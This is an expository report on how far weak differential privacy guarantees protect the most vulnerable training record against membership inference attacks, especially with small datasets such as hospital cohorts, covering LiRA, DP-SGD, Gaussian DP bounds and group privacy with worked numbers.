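# How much weak differential privacy protects against worst-case membership inference when data are scarce

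## Membership inference, differential privacy and the terms of the question

Membership inference means trying to determine whether a given record was in the data used to train a machine-learning model. Differential privacy (DP) is a property of training algorithms that limits how far any such attempt can succeed. The limit depends mainly on a number called epsilon. A smaller epsilon means the model can reveal less about any one record. Small values also reduce accuracy, particularly when data are scarce, so people who train on small datasets often settle for an epsilon so large that it guarantees little protection. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), a practical guide from Google, nevertheless holds that even a weak guarantee has advantages when data and computation are limited. This report examines how much such a guarantee protects the record most exposed to attack.

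### Why membership matters

The standard example of harm is medical. Suppose a hospital trains a model to choose the dose of a drug, using the records of patients who all have the disease that the drug treats. Anyone who can tell that a patient's record is in the training set learns that the patient has the disease, even if the record itself contains nothing secret. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) point this out in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, which brought the attack to machine learning. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) say in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* that revealing someone's presence in a dataset about addiction treatment or mental health can be a violation on its own, although they doubt that attacks often achieve this under realistic conditions.

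Geneticists met the problem earlier. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed how to tell whether a DNA mixture includes a particular person's DNA, even when it makes up less than 0.1% of the total. The same reasoning applies to the average gene frequencies that disease studies used to publish. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust responded by closing public access to these averages. Church, Heeney and colleagues (2009) debated that decision from several sides in *Public Access to Genome-Wide Data*, where the statistician Bruce Weir observed that the test works well when there are many genetic markers or the sample is small. *Haplotype-based membership inference from summary genomic data* describes a 2019 policy under which the NIH again allows broad sharing of summary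 results from most studies.

### How an attack works

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its loss, a measure of error, on the training records. The model then tends to have lower loss on those records, and higher confidence in their correct labels, than on similar records it was not trained on. Overfitting, where a model performs much better on its training data than on new data, widens this difference but is not its only cause. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) analyses privacy risk through both overfitting and influence, meaning how much one record changes the result. Small datasets tend to increase the risk, and *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) names small hospital cohorts as a common source of models that memorise heavily.

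The simplest attack guesses "member" whenever the loss on a record falls below some threshold. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tested this attack on a classifier trained on 25,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs. Among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, where the attack should have been most accurate, its guesses were right 48% of the time, slightly worse than chance. This is because an easy picture has low loss whether or not the model trained on it.

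The same paper introduced the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which gets round this by calibrating the test to each record separately. The attacker gathers data resembling the target's training data and trains many "shadow models" on random samples of it, half of which include the record in question. For each shadow model, the attacker measures the confidence *p* assigned to the record's true label. Raw confidences cluster near 0 and 1, so the attacker converts each one to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which roughly follows a bell curve. The attacker then fits one bell curve, with its own mean and variance, to the scores from models trained on the record, and another to the scores from models trained without it. Finally, the attacker queries the target model, computes its score on the record in the same way, and divides the height of the first curve at that score by the height of the second. If the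 ratio exceeds a chosen threshold, the attacker classifies the record as a member of the training set.

To illustrate the benefit with invented numbers, suppose the scores for a record average 4 when it was in the training data and 1 when it was not, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If the target model is 97% confident, the score is about 3.5, which is about 20 times as likely for a member as for a non-member and so is strong evidence of membership. For an easy record, with averages of 4 and 3.9, the same confidence gives a ratio close to 1, so the attacker learns almost nothing.

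LiRA is based on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, by which no test catches more members at a given false-alarm rate than one that thresholds the true likelihood ratio. LiRA only approximates that ratio, using one number per model and an assumed shape for the distribution of those numbers, but it remains the usual benchmark. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, write that it is still widely regarded as the state of the art for attackers who can train enough shadow models (more than 128), but they found it considerably weaker against models whose developers had taken ordinary precautions against overfitting.

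Scarce data also make vulnerability harder to measure. Researchers who evaluate LiRA rarely have enough fresh records for every shadow training set, so they draw all the sets from one fixed pool, often taking half of it each time. Because the sets overlap, the scores vary too little and the curves fitted to them are too narrow. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this makes records look more vulnerable than they are. When each set takes half the pool, the variance due to sampling shrinks by about half.

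### Counting an attack's errors

An attack's true-positive rate is the share of members that it labels as members, and its false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it labels as members. Early studies mostly reported accuracy on an even mix of members and non-members instead of these rates.

An attack's average accuracy can hide the fact that one person has no privacy. Suppose there are 1,000 people, half of them in the training data, and an attack is right about each person with probability 55%. A second attack is right about one particular woman every time, and about each of the others with probability just under 55%. Both have an average accuracy of 55%. Everyone can plausibly deny having been in the data under the first attack, but the second always reveals whether the woman was in it.

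False positives matter more than accuracy suggests, because members are usually a minority. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 people are in the training data. An attack with a true-positive rate of 50% and a false-positive rate of 40% has 55% accuracy on an even mix of members and non-members. Among these 10,000 people, it flags 500 members and 3,600 non-members, so about 12% of the people it flags are members. An attack with a true-positive rate of 5% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% has a lower accuracy on an even mix, about 52%. But it flags 50 members and 9 non-members, so about 85% of the people it flags are members.

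Carlini and colleagues therefore recommended reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%, and most later work does so. Attacks rank differently on this measure. On CIFAR-10, the simple loss attack and LiRA had similar accuracies, 59.4% and 63.8%, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1% the loss attack found essentially no members, while LiRA found 8.4% of them.

Even this figure is an average over people. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, illustrate this with a contrived "defence" that outputs 1 if one fixed person is in the dataset and 0 otherwise. It exposes that person completely, but when attacks are evaluated over the whole dataset *D*, their true-positive rate can exceed their false-positive rate by at most 1/|*D*|. The defence therefore looks better as the dataset grows.

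Assessing the risk to one exposed person requires the attack's true-positive and false-positive rates for that person's record. To estimate them, a researcher trains the model many times on varying data, sometimes with the record and sometimes without. The true-positive rate is the share of runs with the record in which the attack reports "member", and the false-positive rate is the share of runs without the record in which it does so. This requires training a great many models, so most papers report population rates instead, which can differ greatly from the rates for a single record.

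### Differential privacy and DP-SGD

DP starts from the algorithm instead of any particular attack. Let *A* be a randomised algorithm, for instance a training procedure whose output is a model, and let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them has a single extra record. *A* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible outputs,

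P[*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · P[*A*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ.

Under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adding or removing one person's record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. If ε and δ are both 0, the output has the same distribution whatever the data, so it is perfectly private but useless. The factor e^ε is about 2.7 at ε = 1, nearly 3,000 at ε = 8 and about ten trillion at ε = 30. The trade-off curve translates these factors into limits on attackers by giving the lowest miss rate that any attack can achieve at each false-positive rate.

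The allowance δ also needs to be small, because an algorithm could satisfy the definition and still, with probability δ for each record, produce an output that proves the record was in the dataset. With *n* records, the expected number of people exposed is δ*n*, so Ponomareva and colleagues advise a δ far below 1/*n*. The usual noise-adding methods do not fail so abruptly. Ponomareva and colleagues also warn against comparing epsilons across definitions. In some definitions, neighbouring datasets differ by the replacement of a record instead of its addition or removal, which makes a given epsilon roughly twice as strong a guarantee.

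The standard way to train a neural network with such a guarantee is DP-SGD, which modifies stochastic gradient descent, the ordinary method of training in small steps. Each step works as follows.

1. Sample a batch. Each of the *N* records enters it independently with probability *B*/*N*, where *B* is the intended batch size.
2. For each record in the batch, compute the gradient, the direction in which the parameters should move to reduce the loss on that record. Then clip it: if its length exceeds a fixed limit *C*, scale it down to length *C*. With *C* = 1, a gradient of length 4 shrinks to a quarter of its size and one of length 0.5 stays as it is.
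3. Add the clipped gradients together.
4. Add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ*C* to every coordinate of the sum.
5. Divide by *B*, multiply by the learning rate, and move the parameters by the result.

Clipping caps how much any one record can contribute to the sum, and the noise is proportional to that cap, so it can mask even the most unusual record. Each step weakens the protection, and the final epsilon depends on the noise level σ, the fraction *B*/*N* of the data in each batch and the number of steps. For a million records, batches of 5,000 and σ = 1, Ponomareva and colleagues calculate an epsilon of 0.59 after one pass through the data and 4.62 after a hundred (with δ at one in a million). To match that *B*/*N*, a hospital with 1,000 records would need batches of five patients, and the noise would then swamp the sum.

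### Weak guarantees, worst cases and limited data

In this report, a weak guarantee has an epsilon of about 8 or more. A weak guarantee is also nominal if its epsilon is above roughly 30, where the proof rules out almost no attack. Ponomareva and colleagues class an epsilon of up to 1 as strong, up to 10 as reasonable, and above 10 as weak or no formal protection, so their middle tier includes some guarantees that count as weak here.

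"Worst case" is more ambiguous, because researchers use it in three senses. In attack studies it often means the most vulnerable natural record, which belongs to the person in the dataset whose membership is easiest to detect. An unusual or mislabeled patient is a likely candidate. This sense is closest to what a hospital or its patients would care about, and the phrase has this meaning below unless otherwise specified.

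Finding the most vulnerable record can require thousands of models, so researchers often plant a vulnerable record, called a canary, instead. In one experiment, Aerni and colleagues used mislabelled images as canaries and found them nearly as easy for an attack to detect as the most vulnerable natural image. This is an empirical result for one dataset, and Jälkö and colleagues caution that real records may be more or less vulnerable than the canaries used in their place.

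The definition of DP contains a stricter worst case than either. The inequality has to hold for every dataset and every added record, including pathological choices such as an empty dataset or a dataset with a single adversarial record, both mentioned in *Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy*. It also has to hold against an attacker who knows every other record and wants only to learn whether the last one was present. *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning* (Tobaben, Ito and colleagues, 2024) explains that membership attacks such as LiRA usually assume a much weaker attacker, who knows the distribution the data came from but not the data themselves. The rest of the training set therefore adds to this attacker's uncertainty.

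A limit that holds in the adversarial case therefore also protects natural records, possibly by a wide margin. But a failed attack on a hospital's most unusual patient does not show that an adversarially built dataset would be safe. Because the formal limit from a weak guarantee is so loose, any practical value has to come largely from the extra margin for natural records.

Limited data means either a dataset of tens to a few thousand records, or a larger one with few examples of each class. The second condition matters because a classifier may have to learn a rare diagnosis from five patients, however many healthy people the dataset includes. Tobaben and colleagues therefore count "shots", the number of examples per class. Limited data often come with limited computing power, which restricts the batch sizes and number of training runs a small clinic or research group can use. This makes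 it harder for them to make a stricter epsilon workable.

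## What a large epsilon proves about every possible attack

If only epsilon and delta are known about an algorithm, an epsilon of 8 or more guarantees almost no protection against membership inference. The guarantee is much stronger when the kind of noise is also known. For the noise that DP-SGD uses, an epsilon of 8 still rules out most detections at a low false-positive rate.

### The limit from epsilon and delta alone

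However elaborate an attack is, it sorts the models that training could produce into those for which it answers "member" and those for which it does not. Let *S* be the set of models that lead to the answer "member". If the record was in the training data, the probability of getting a model in *S* is the attack's true-positive rate (TPR). If the record was absent, that probability is the false-positive rate (FPR). Putting these two probabilities into the definition of DP gives

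TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

The definition also holds for the models outside *S*, and with the two datasets exchanged. So 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ, which rearranges to

TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − δ − FPR).

An attack has to obey both inequalities, so the smaller right-hand side is the limit. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues, 2025) treats this pair of inequalities as equivalent to the definition of differential privacy, so translating it into error rates loses no information. The numbers below assume a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a delta of 10⁻⁵.

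| Epsilon | e^ε · FPR + δ | 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − δ − FPR) | Highest possible TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 63.2% | 0.27% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 98.2% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 298% | 99.97% | 99.97% |
| 200 | far above 100% | 100%, to more than 80 decimal places | 100% |

At epsilon 1, an attacker can do less than three times as well as random guessing. The limit rises quickly, reaching 99.9% by an epsilon of 6.9. Raising epsilon further hardly matters because the limit is already close to 100%.

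Some algorithms leak as much as their epsilon allows. For example, a program could check whether a certain person is in a dataset, then report the truth with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite otherwise. This is randomised response, and it satisfies DP with the stated epsilon and a delta of zero. At epsilon 8, it gives the wrong answer about once in 3,000 runs. Nobody would call such a program private, so any argument that an epsilon of 8 is acceptable needs support beyond the value of epsilon itself. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) calls the worst-case implications of an epsilon near 8 "dubious" for this reason.

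### What an attacker can come to believe

The same limit can be put in terms of belief. Suppose an attacker starts with some probability that a patient's record was in the data, then sees the model and updates. By Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, meaning how much more probable this model is with the record than without it. When delta is zero, DP caps that ratio at e^ε. The attacker's final belief is therefore at most

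sigmoid(ε + log(*p*/(1 − *p*))),

where *p* is the starting probability and sigmoid(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). Lassila, Östman and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks*, build an attack on an expression of the same form, with evidence measured from shadow models in place of epsilon.

An attacker who starts with a 1% belief that a record is a member can reach at most 2.7% at epsilon 1, 36% at epsilon 4 and 97% at epsilon 8. From a starting point of 50%, the limits are 73%, 98% and 99.97%. For the 50% case the formula reduces to 1/(1 + e^(−ε)), and *Quantifying identifiability to choose and audit ε in differentially private deep learning* (Bernau, Keller and colleagues, 2021) proposes using it to choose epsilon. Under this rule, a data owner who wants to keep the attacker's belief below 90% would need an epsilon of at most 2.2, which rules out every weak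 guarantee.

Bernau and colleagues use the attacker from the definition of DP, who knows every other record, and let this attacker watch every step of training. They prove that protection against this attacker implies protection against one who knows only the distribution of the data, since a well-informed attacker can always ignore what they know. Proofs that assume a less informed attacker can give tighter limits, but they require assumptions about the data.

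When delta is above zero, the limit on belief can fail, though rarely. Sørensen, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy*, work out how rarely. They show that an algorithm with a given epsilon and delta also keeps the likelihood ratio within e^ε′, for any ε′ larger than ε, except with probability at most

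δ · (1 + e^(−ε′)) / (1 − e^(ε−ε′)).

With an epsilon of 8 and a delta of 10⁻⁵, raising the limit to ε′ = 9 reduces the chance of failure to at most 1.6 in 100,000. Sørensen and colleagues derived an upper bound on how often their limits on belief fail when the noise is Gaussian. In simulations over many settings, the limits failed several orders of magnitude less often than this bound allows. This is reassuring about delta, but it doesn't reduce the factor e^ε, which is the main difficulty with a weak guarantee.

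### Trade-off curves and the Gaussian case

An algorithm that satisfies one pair of epsilon and delta also satisfies others. A model trained with an epsilon of 8 at a delta of 10⁻⁵ also satisfies smaller epsilons at larger deltas, and larger epsilons at smaller deltas. Each pair rules out some combinations of an attack's error rates. The algorithm's trade-off curve is the boundary of the combinations that no pair rules out.

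The curve can differ greatly from what a single pair of epsilon and delta suggests. Kulynych's *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ! Reporting privacy guarantees in machine learning* gives the example of an algorithm that adds Gaussian noise, with an epsilon of 2 and a delta of 10⁻⁵. That pair alone would allow an attack with a false-positive rate and a miss rate of about 12% each. On the algorithm's actual curve, the two rates are equal at about 40%, which is not far from guessing.

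For Gaussian noise the whole curve depends on a single number, μ. Imagine that the attacker sees one number drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred at 0 if the record was absent and at μ if it was present. An algorithm satisfies μ-Gaussian DP if attacking it is at least as hard as telling these two bell curves apart from a single draw. The best strategy is to answer "member" when the number exceeds some threshold, and the threshold determines both error rates. The resulting limit is

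TPR = Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + μ),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below *x*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

To use this with a published epsilon and delta, one needs the matching μ. It is the solution of

δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

*Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) lists a μ of 1.67 for an epsilon of 8 and a delta of 10⁻⁵. A false-positive rate of 0.1% requires a threshold 3.09 standard deviations above the non-member centre. That threshold is 3.09 − 1.67 = 1.42 standard deviations above the member centre, and a normally distributed variable exceeds it 7.8% of the time. The best possible attack therefore detects the record in 7.8% of training runs that include it, compared with the generic limit of 99.97%.

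The 7.8% bound can also be traced to a specific pair of epsilon and delta. The same algorithm satisfies an epsilon of 3.77 at a delta of 0.035, and with these values the generic inequality gives 43 × 0.1% + 3.5%, which is the same 7.8%. On its own, a delta that large would look reckless, since it seems to allow complete exposure in 3.5% of runs.

Solving for μ at other epsilons, with delta still at 10⁻⁵, gives these limits at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

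| Epsilon | μ | Highest possible TPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.24% |
| 4 | 0.92 | 1.5% |
| 8 | 1.67 | 7.8% |
| 10 | 2.00 | 13.8% |
| 17.3 | 3.09 | 50% |
| 30 | 4.66 | 94% |
| 200 | 16.2 | 100% |

If we know that the noise is Gaussian, we can still guarantee a good deal of protection at an epsilon of 8 or 10, about half of it at 17, and very little at 30. At 200, the best attack would miss fewer than one member in 10³⁸, so the guarantee offers practically no protection with or without the Gaussian assumption.

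The algorithm that the US Census Bureau used to protect the 2020 census falls near the middle of this range. Gomez and colleagues put its μ at 2.70, which corresponds to an epsilon of about 14.6 at a delta of 10⁻⁵. For that μ, the formula allows detection in up to 35% of runs at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

Under the 7.8% limit, the best attack rarely answers "member", but that answer is strong evidence because it is 78 times as likely for someone in the data as for someone outside it. It would make an attacker who began at 50% almost 99% sure, and one who began at 1% 44% sure. The evidence in a typical run is much weaker. With μ at 1.67, the median likelihood ratio for a record that was in the data is about 4, which raises a belief of 1% to 4% and one of 50% to 80%. Among runs that include the record, an attacker who starts at 1% ends above 50% in about 3%, and reaches the generic limit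 of 97% in about 4 in 100,000.

The result also depends on how many false positives the attacker will tolerate. Kulynych and Honkela (2026), in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*, compare guarantees by the ratio of true-positive rate to false-positive rate. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an epsilon of 8 with Gaussian noise has a ratio of 78, about the same as an epsilon of 4.4 with a delta of zero. At a false-positive rate of 0.001%, the ratio rises to about 470, although the attack then finds fewer than 0.5% of members. For guarantees with a delta of zero, they suggest dividing epsilon by 5 to get a μ that is at least as safe for general use. Applied to an epsilon of 8, the rule would give a μ of 1.6.

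Delta matters here too, and it tends to be larger for small datasets because the advised value depends on the number of records. A hospital with 1,000 patients might accept a delta of 10⁻⁴, while a company with a hundred million users would want 10⁻⁹ or less. At an epsilon of 8, the highest possible true-positive rate is about 11% with a delta of 10⁻⁴ and about 3% with a delta of 10⁻⁹. Gomez and colleagues point out that an epsilon of 8 at a delta of 10⁻⁹ is more private than an epsilon of 6 at 10⁻⁵. Two papers that report an epsilon of 8 may therefore describe rather different levels of protection, usually weaker for the smaller dataset.

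### How closely DP-SGD follows the Gaussian curve

Each step of DP-SGD adds Gaussian noise, but the batches are chosen at random, so the attacker does not know which steps used the record. The evidence from each step is therefore a mixture of two cases, which complicates the curve. Earlier researchers derived a value of μ that becomes exact as the number of steps goes to infinity, but it can overstate privacy for real training runs.

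Gomez and colleagues avoid the problem by working numerically. They compute the curve for the actual noise level, batch fraction and number of steps, then find the smallest μ whose Gaussian curve never shows more privacy than the computed one. They measure the remaining gap by regret, which is how far the computed curve has to shift along both axes before the Gaussian curve is at least as private everywhere. A regret below 1% means the Gaussian curve overstates the largest advantage any attack can have (its true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate) by at most 2 percentage points.

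The main example is an image classifier that reached 81.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an epsilon of 8 and a delta of 10⁻⁵. It trained for 2,000 steps, on about a third of the data at a time, with a noise multiplier σ of 9.4. The smallest valid μ is 1.57, with a regret of 0.1%, compared with about 21% for the single pair of epsilon and delta. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the true curve limits the true-positive rate to 61%, while the pair alone would allow more than 99.9%.

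As a rule of thumb, they found a regret below 1% whenever σ was at least 2 and training ran for at least 400 steps. Weak guarantees often come from runs with less noise than that, so each run's fit has to be checked. The fit can fail, for example, when DP-SGD makes a single pass over the data and samples each batch independently. Every record then has about a 37% chance of never entering any batch, so no attack can find much more than 63% of members, even if the noise is negligible. No Gaussian curve with a large μ has that ceiling. After ten passes, the ceiling is gone because the chance that a record is never used is below 0.005%.

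If a dataset is small enough to fit into every batch, there is no random sampling, so the curve is exactly Gaussian with μ = √*T*/σ after *T* steps. A clinic that trains for 100 full-batch steps with σ = 6 gets a μ of 1.67, which corresponds to an epsilon of 8 at a delta of 10⁻⁵.

The Gaussian calculation applies only when the algorithm is known to satisfy a Gaussian guarantee. Gomez and colleagues prove that for any epsilon and any positive delta, some algorithm satisfies (epsilon, delta)-differential privacy but no Gaussian guarantee, for instance because it occasionally publishes a record outright. Someone who has only a vendor's statement that "epsilon is 8" therefore has to use the generic limit.

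*Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) shows that even one pass over shuffled data leaves the worst-case attacker a substantial advantage unless the noise exceeds a threshold. Adding that much noise reduces accuracy. A similar but slightly weaker limit applies to independently sampled batches. More careful accounting can therefore recover only part of the privacy that a large epsilon seems to lose. These results concern the worst case in the definition, and experiments are needed to tell whether real attacks come near it.

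### Choosing the noise from the attack risk

Epsilon is an awkward intermediate step if the aim is to limit attacks. Practitioners usually choose an epsilon, find the noise that achieves it, and then translate the epsilon into attack rates using the generic limit. In *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy*, Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2024) instead set a target directly, such as a maximum true-positive rate at a given false-positive rate, and search for the least noise that meets it. More noise always lowers the risk, so a binary search is enough.

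Suppose a hospital wants no attack to detect a patient with probability above 10% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The generic limit would require an epsilon of 4.6. Under the Gaussian curve, a μ of 1.81 is enough, which corresponds to an epsilon of about 8.8 at a delta of 10⁻⁵, a guarantee this report calls weak. For full-batch training, the hospital could then use about 1.7 times less noise and still meet its target.

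In their experiments, Kulynych and colleagues reduced the noise by up to a factor of two. This raised accuracy by as much as 18 percentage points at the same attack risk when they fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 to classify the sentiment of film reviews.

The choice of target matters a great deal. Kulynych and colleagues warn against calibrating to an attack's average accuracy, because the resulting model can be more exposed at low false-positive rates than one calibrated in the usual way. Accuracy is nevertheless attractive because it can lead to simple formulas. In October 2026, Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD*, published one for a variant of DP-SGD that uses each record exactly once per pass, at a randomly chosen step. With *M* steps per pass, *E* passes and noise multiplier σ, no attack on the finished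 model can be right more often than

1/2 + (1/4) · √((1 + (e^(1/σ²) − 1)/*M*)^*E* − 1),

if membership and non-membership are equally likely beforehand. For 100 steps per pass, ten passes and σ = 1.737, this gives 55%. The formula can be solved for σ in about a microsecond, where the usual search with numerical software can take minutes or hours.

Ertan and van Dijk also derived the exact value that this convenient formula approximates. Solving for σ with the exact value takes about ten seconds. For a limit of 55%, the formula overestimated the necessary noise by 15% to 25%, and switching to the exact value improved average accuracy by 0.4 to 2.4 percentage points on four classification tasks. The formula becomes looser as the permitted risk rises, so it is least useful for weak guarantees.

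Ertan and van Dijk state that a limit on accuracy does little to constrain attacks with few false positives. A limit of 55% allows the true-positive rate to exceed the false-positive rate by 10 percentage points anywhere on the curve, so at a false-positive rate of 0.1% an attack could in principle detect 10.1% of members. That is worse than the 7.8% allowed by the Gaussian curve for an epsilon of 8, although that curve permits an average accuracy of 80%. For their own training method, they give a second limit that shrinks with the false-positive rate and lowers the 10.1% to at most 0.92%. A hospital worried about its most exposed patient would need a limit of this second kind.

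### When one person contributes several records

All these limits apply to adding or removing one record. Medical datasets often hold several records from the same patient, such as repeated scans or many patches cut from one tissue sample. An attacker who wants to know whether the patient took part can use the evidence from all of them.

The definition still gives some protection, known as group privacy. Removing *k* records one at a time passes through *k* pairs of neighbouring datasets, and each pair can multiply the probability of an outcome by e^ε. The total factor is e^(*k*ε), so a patient with *k* images has a guarantee of *k* times epsilon. Delta grows much faster, because each step also multiplies the deltas accumulated so far. It becomes

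δ · (1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((*k*−1)ε)).

If the guarantee for each image has an epsilon of 8 and a delta of 10⁻⁵, the guarantee for a patient with two images has an epsilon of 16 and a delta of 0.03. With three images, delta is above 1, so the guarantee doesn't limit any attack.

The Gaussian guarantee weakens more slowly as records repeat, because a group of *k* records only multiplies μ by *k*. With a per-record epsilon of 8 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the highest possible true-positive rate is 7.8% for a patient with one image, 60% for a patient with two and 97% for a patient with three. With a per-record epsilon of 1, the limit is about 1% for a patient with three images and about 34% for a patient with ten.

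A report of epsilon should also state the unit of protection, meaning the data that the definition adds or removes. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to generating private synthetic data, observes that most work on images protects each image separately, which may be appropriate if each person contributed at most one. Otherwise, it recommends protecting everything a user contributed. It notes that "user" can mean the person who supplied the image or a person who appears in it, and that linking images to the people shown in them may be impractical or create new privacy problems. Linking records to people is usually easier for hospitals, because their records already carry a patient identifier.

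*P3SGD* (2019), a method for classifying pathology images, defines neighbouring datasets as ones that differ by all the images of a single patient. The paper treats image-level protection as insufficient because each patient supplies many patches of tissue.

One of the two main ways to obtain such a guarantee is to cap the number of records per person at *k* and train with an epsilon small enough that the group guarantee is acceptable. *Learning with User-Level Privacy* (2021) notes that this adds a lot of noise and significantly harms the model. The other is to change the training algorithm. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes a version of DP-SGD that samples people instead of records and clips each person's combined contribution. The noise then covers the whole person, however many records they supplied, so no excess records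 need to be discarded.

Protecting whole patients instead of individual scans reduces the number of units in an already small dataset. A thousand scans from 200 patients count as 200 units, so a batch of 20 patients is a tenth of the data, while a batch of 20 scans is a fiftieth. At the same batch size, each patient is therefore used in a larger share of the training steps, and the same epsilon requires more noise. More scans of the same patients do not add units, and *Learning with User-Level Privacy* finds conditions under which recruiting more people is always better than collecting more samples from each.

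## Proofs that assume a less informed attacker

The limits in the previous section hold even against an attacker who knows every training record except the one in question. Real attackers rarely know that much, and several papers prove tighter limits by assuming they know less. These proofs help explain why models with a large epsilon often withstand attacks, at least when the training set is a random sample of a larger population. They help much less with a small clinic or a rare-disease cohort, where an attacker may already know most of the participants. With DP-SGD, some of the resistance doesn't depend on the attacker knowing less, because Gaussian noise alone limits the detection rate to 7.8% at an epsilon of 8 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

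### Practical membership privacy

Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference*, define a property that they call practical membership privacy. It starts from a parent set *X* of 2*n* records, for instance all the patients of a hospital. The data owner picks *n* of them at random as the training set *D*. The attacker knows *X*, the training algorithm *A* and the finished model, but not which half the owner picked. With delta at zero, the algorithm has practical membership privacy with parameter ε* if, for every record *x* in *X* and every set *S* of possible outputs,

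e^(−ε*) ≤ P[*A*(*D*) ∈ *S* | *x* ∈ *D*] / P[*A*(*D*) ∈ *S* | *x* ∉ *D*] ≤ e^ε*.

Practical membership privacy counts the random choice of the other records as well as the algorithm's randomness, whereas DP treats the other records as fixed. The less informed attacker can be right about a record's membership with probability at most 1/(1 + e^(−ε*)), for every record in *X*, including the most vulnerable. Any algorithm that satisfies DP with a delta of zero also has practical membership privacy, with an ε* no larger than its epsilon and sometimes much smaller.

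An example from one of their proofs shows how much protection an attacker's uncertainty alone can give. The parent set is the numbers 0 to 5. The owner picks three of them, adds them up, and publishes the remainder after dividing by 6. The program adds no noise, so it isn't differentially private for any finite epsilon, and anyone who knows two of the chosen numbers can work out the third. An attacker who knows only the parent set learns far less. Two of the ten selections that include 0 give a remainder of 1, as does one of the ten that leave 0 out, so seeing that remainder raises the attacker's belief that 0 is in the data from 50% to 67%. No other remainder reveals more about any number, so ε* is about 0.69. When the owner picks six numbers out of twelve, ε* falls below 0.08.

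Lowy and colleagues give an example using the exponential mechanism, a private algorithm that picks an answer from a list and favours the better ones. The task was to pick the candidate point with the smallest average distance to six records drawn from a parent set of twelve. An epsilon of 28.5 became an ε* of about 2.14. This lowers the limit on how often the attacker can be right from practically 100% to 89%, which is a real improvement but still weak protection for patients.

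Little of that fall comes from the attacker's ignorance. Lowy and colleagues attribute it mainly to the data, which are far from the worst case. Within this parent set, they calculate an epsilon of 5 even for an attacker who knows all the other records. The 28.5 is also higher than necessary. It comes from a general formula that limits how much one record can shift a candidate's score, including shifts that affect all candidates equally and so do not change which one the algorithm picks. The candidates here are −1 and 1, and the records lie between −10 and 10, so counting only differences between candidates gives an epsilon of at most 28.5 × 4/22, or about 5.2, for any dataset. The attacker's ignorance therefore accounts for a drop from roughly 5 to 2.14, which lowers the limit on accuracy from 99% to 89%.

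The same slack affects a case with extreme outliers, where an epsilon of 10 became an ε* of 0.123 and the limit on accuracy fell to 53%. If we count only differences, the worst-case epsilon is at most 0.4, so even an attacker who knew every other record could be right no more than 60% of the time.

These simulations used six records because computing time grows exponentially with *n*. Lowy and colleagues expect larger datasets to give more protection because the attacker would be less certain. For a noisy average of 100 records, an epsilon of 5 became an ε* of 1, but with a delta of 0.01, which is 1/*n* and far looser than usually advised. Neither algorithm is DP-SGD, and extending the analysis to it is hard because practical membership privacy doesn't add up over successive releases as DP does. Each release can reduce the uncertainty that the next one relies on. Lowy and colleagues offer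 their definition as a way to interpret epsilon and advise against substituting it for DP.

### Training on part of a larger pool

In *Bounding Membership Inference*, Thudi, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) also start from a pool of records that the attacker may know completely, and each record enters the training set independently with probability *p*. They prove an upper limit on an attack's precision, the probability that a record it flags is a member. When delta is zero, this limit equals the previous section's limit on belief, with *p* as the starting belief.

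The proof pairs each possible training set that contains the record with the same set without it. DP limits how much the model's distribution can differ between the two sets, and the sampling makes them occur in the ratio *p* to 1 − *p*. Because the argument applies to each pair separately, it holds even if the attacker knows every other training record, as long as the attacker is unsure whether the owner sampled this one.

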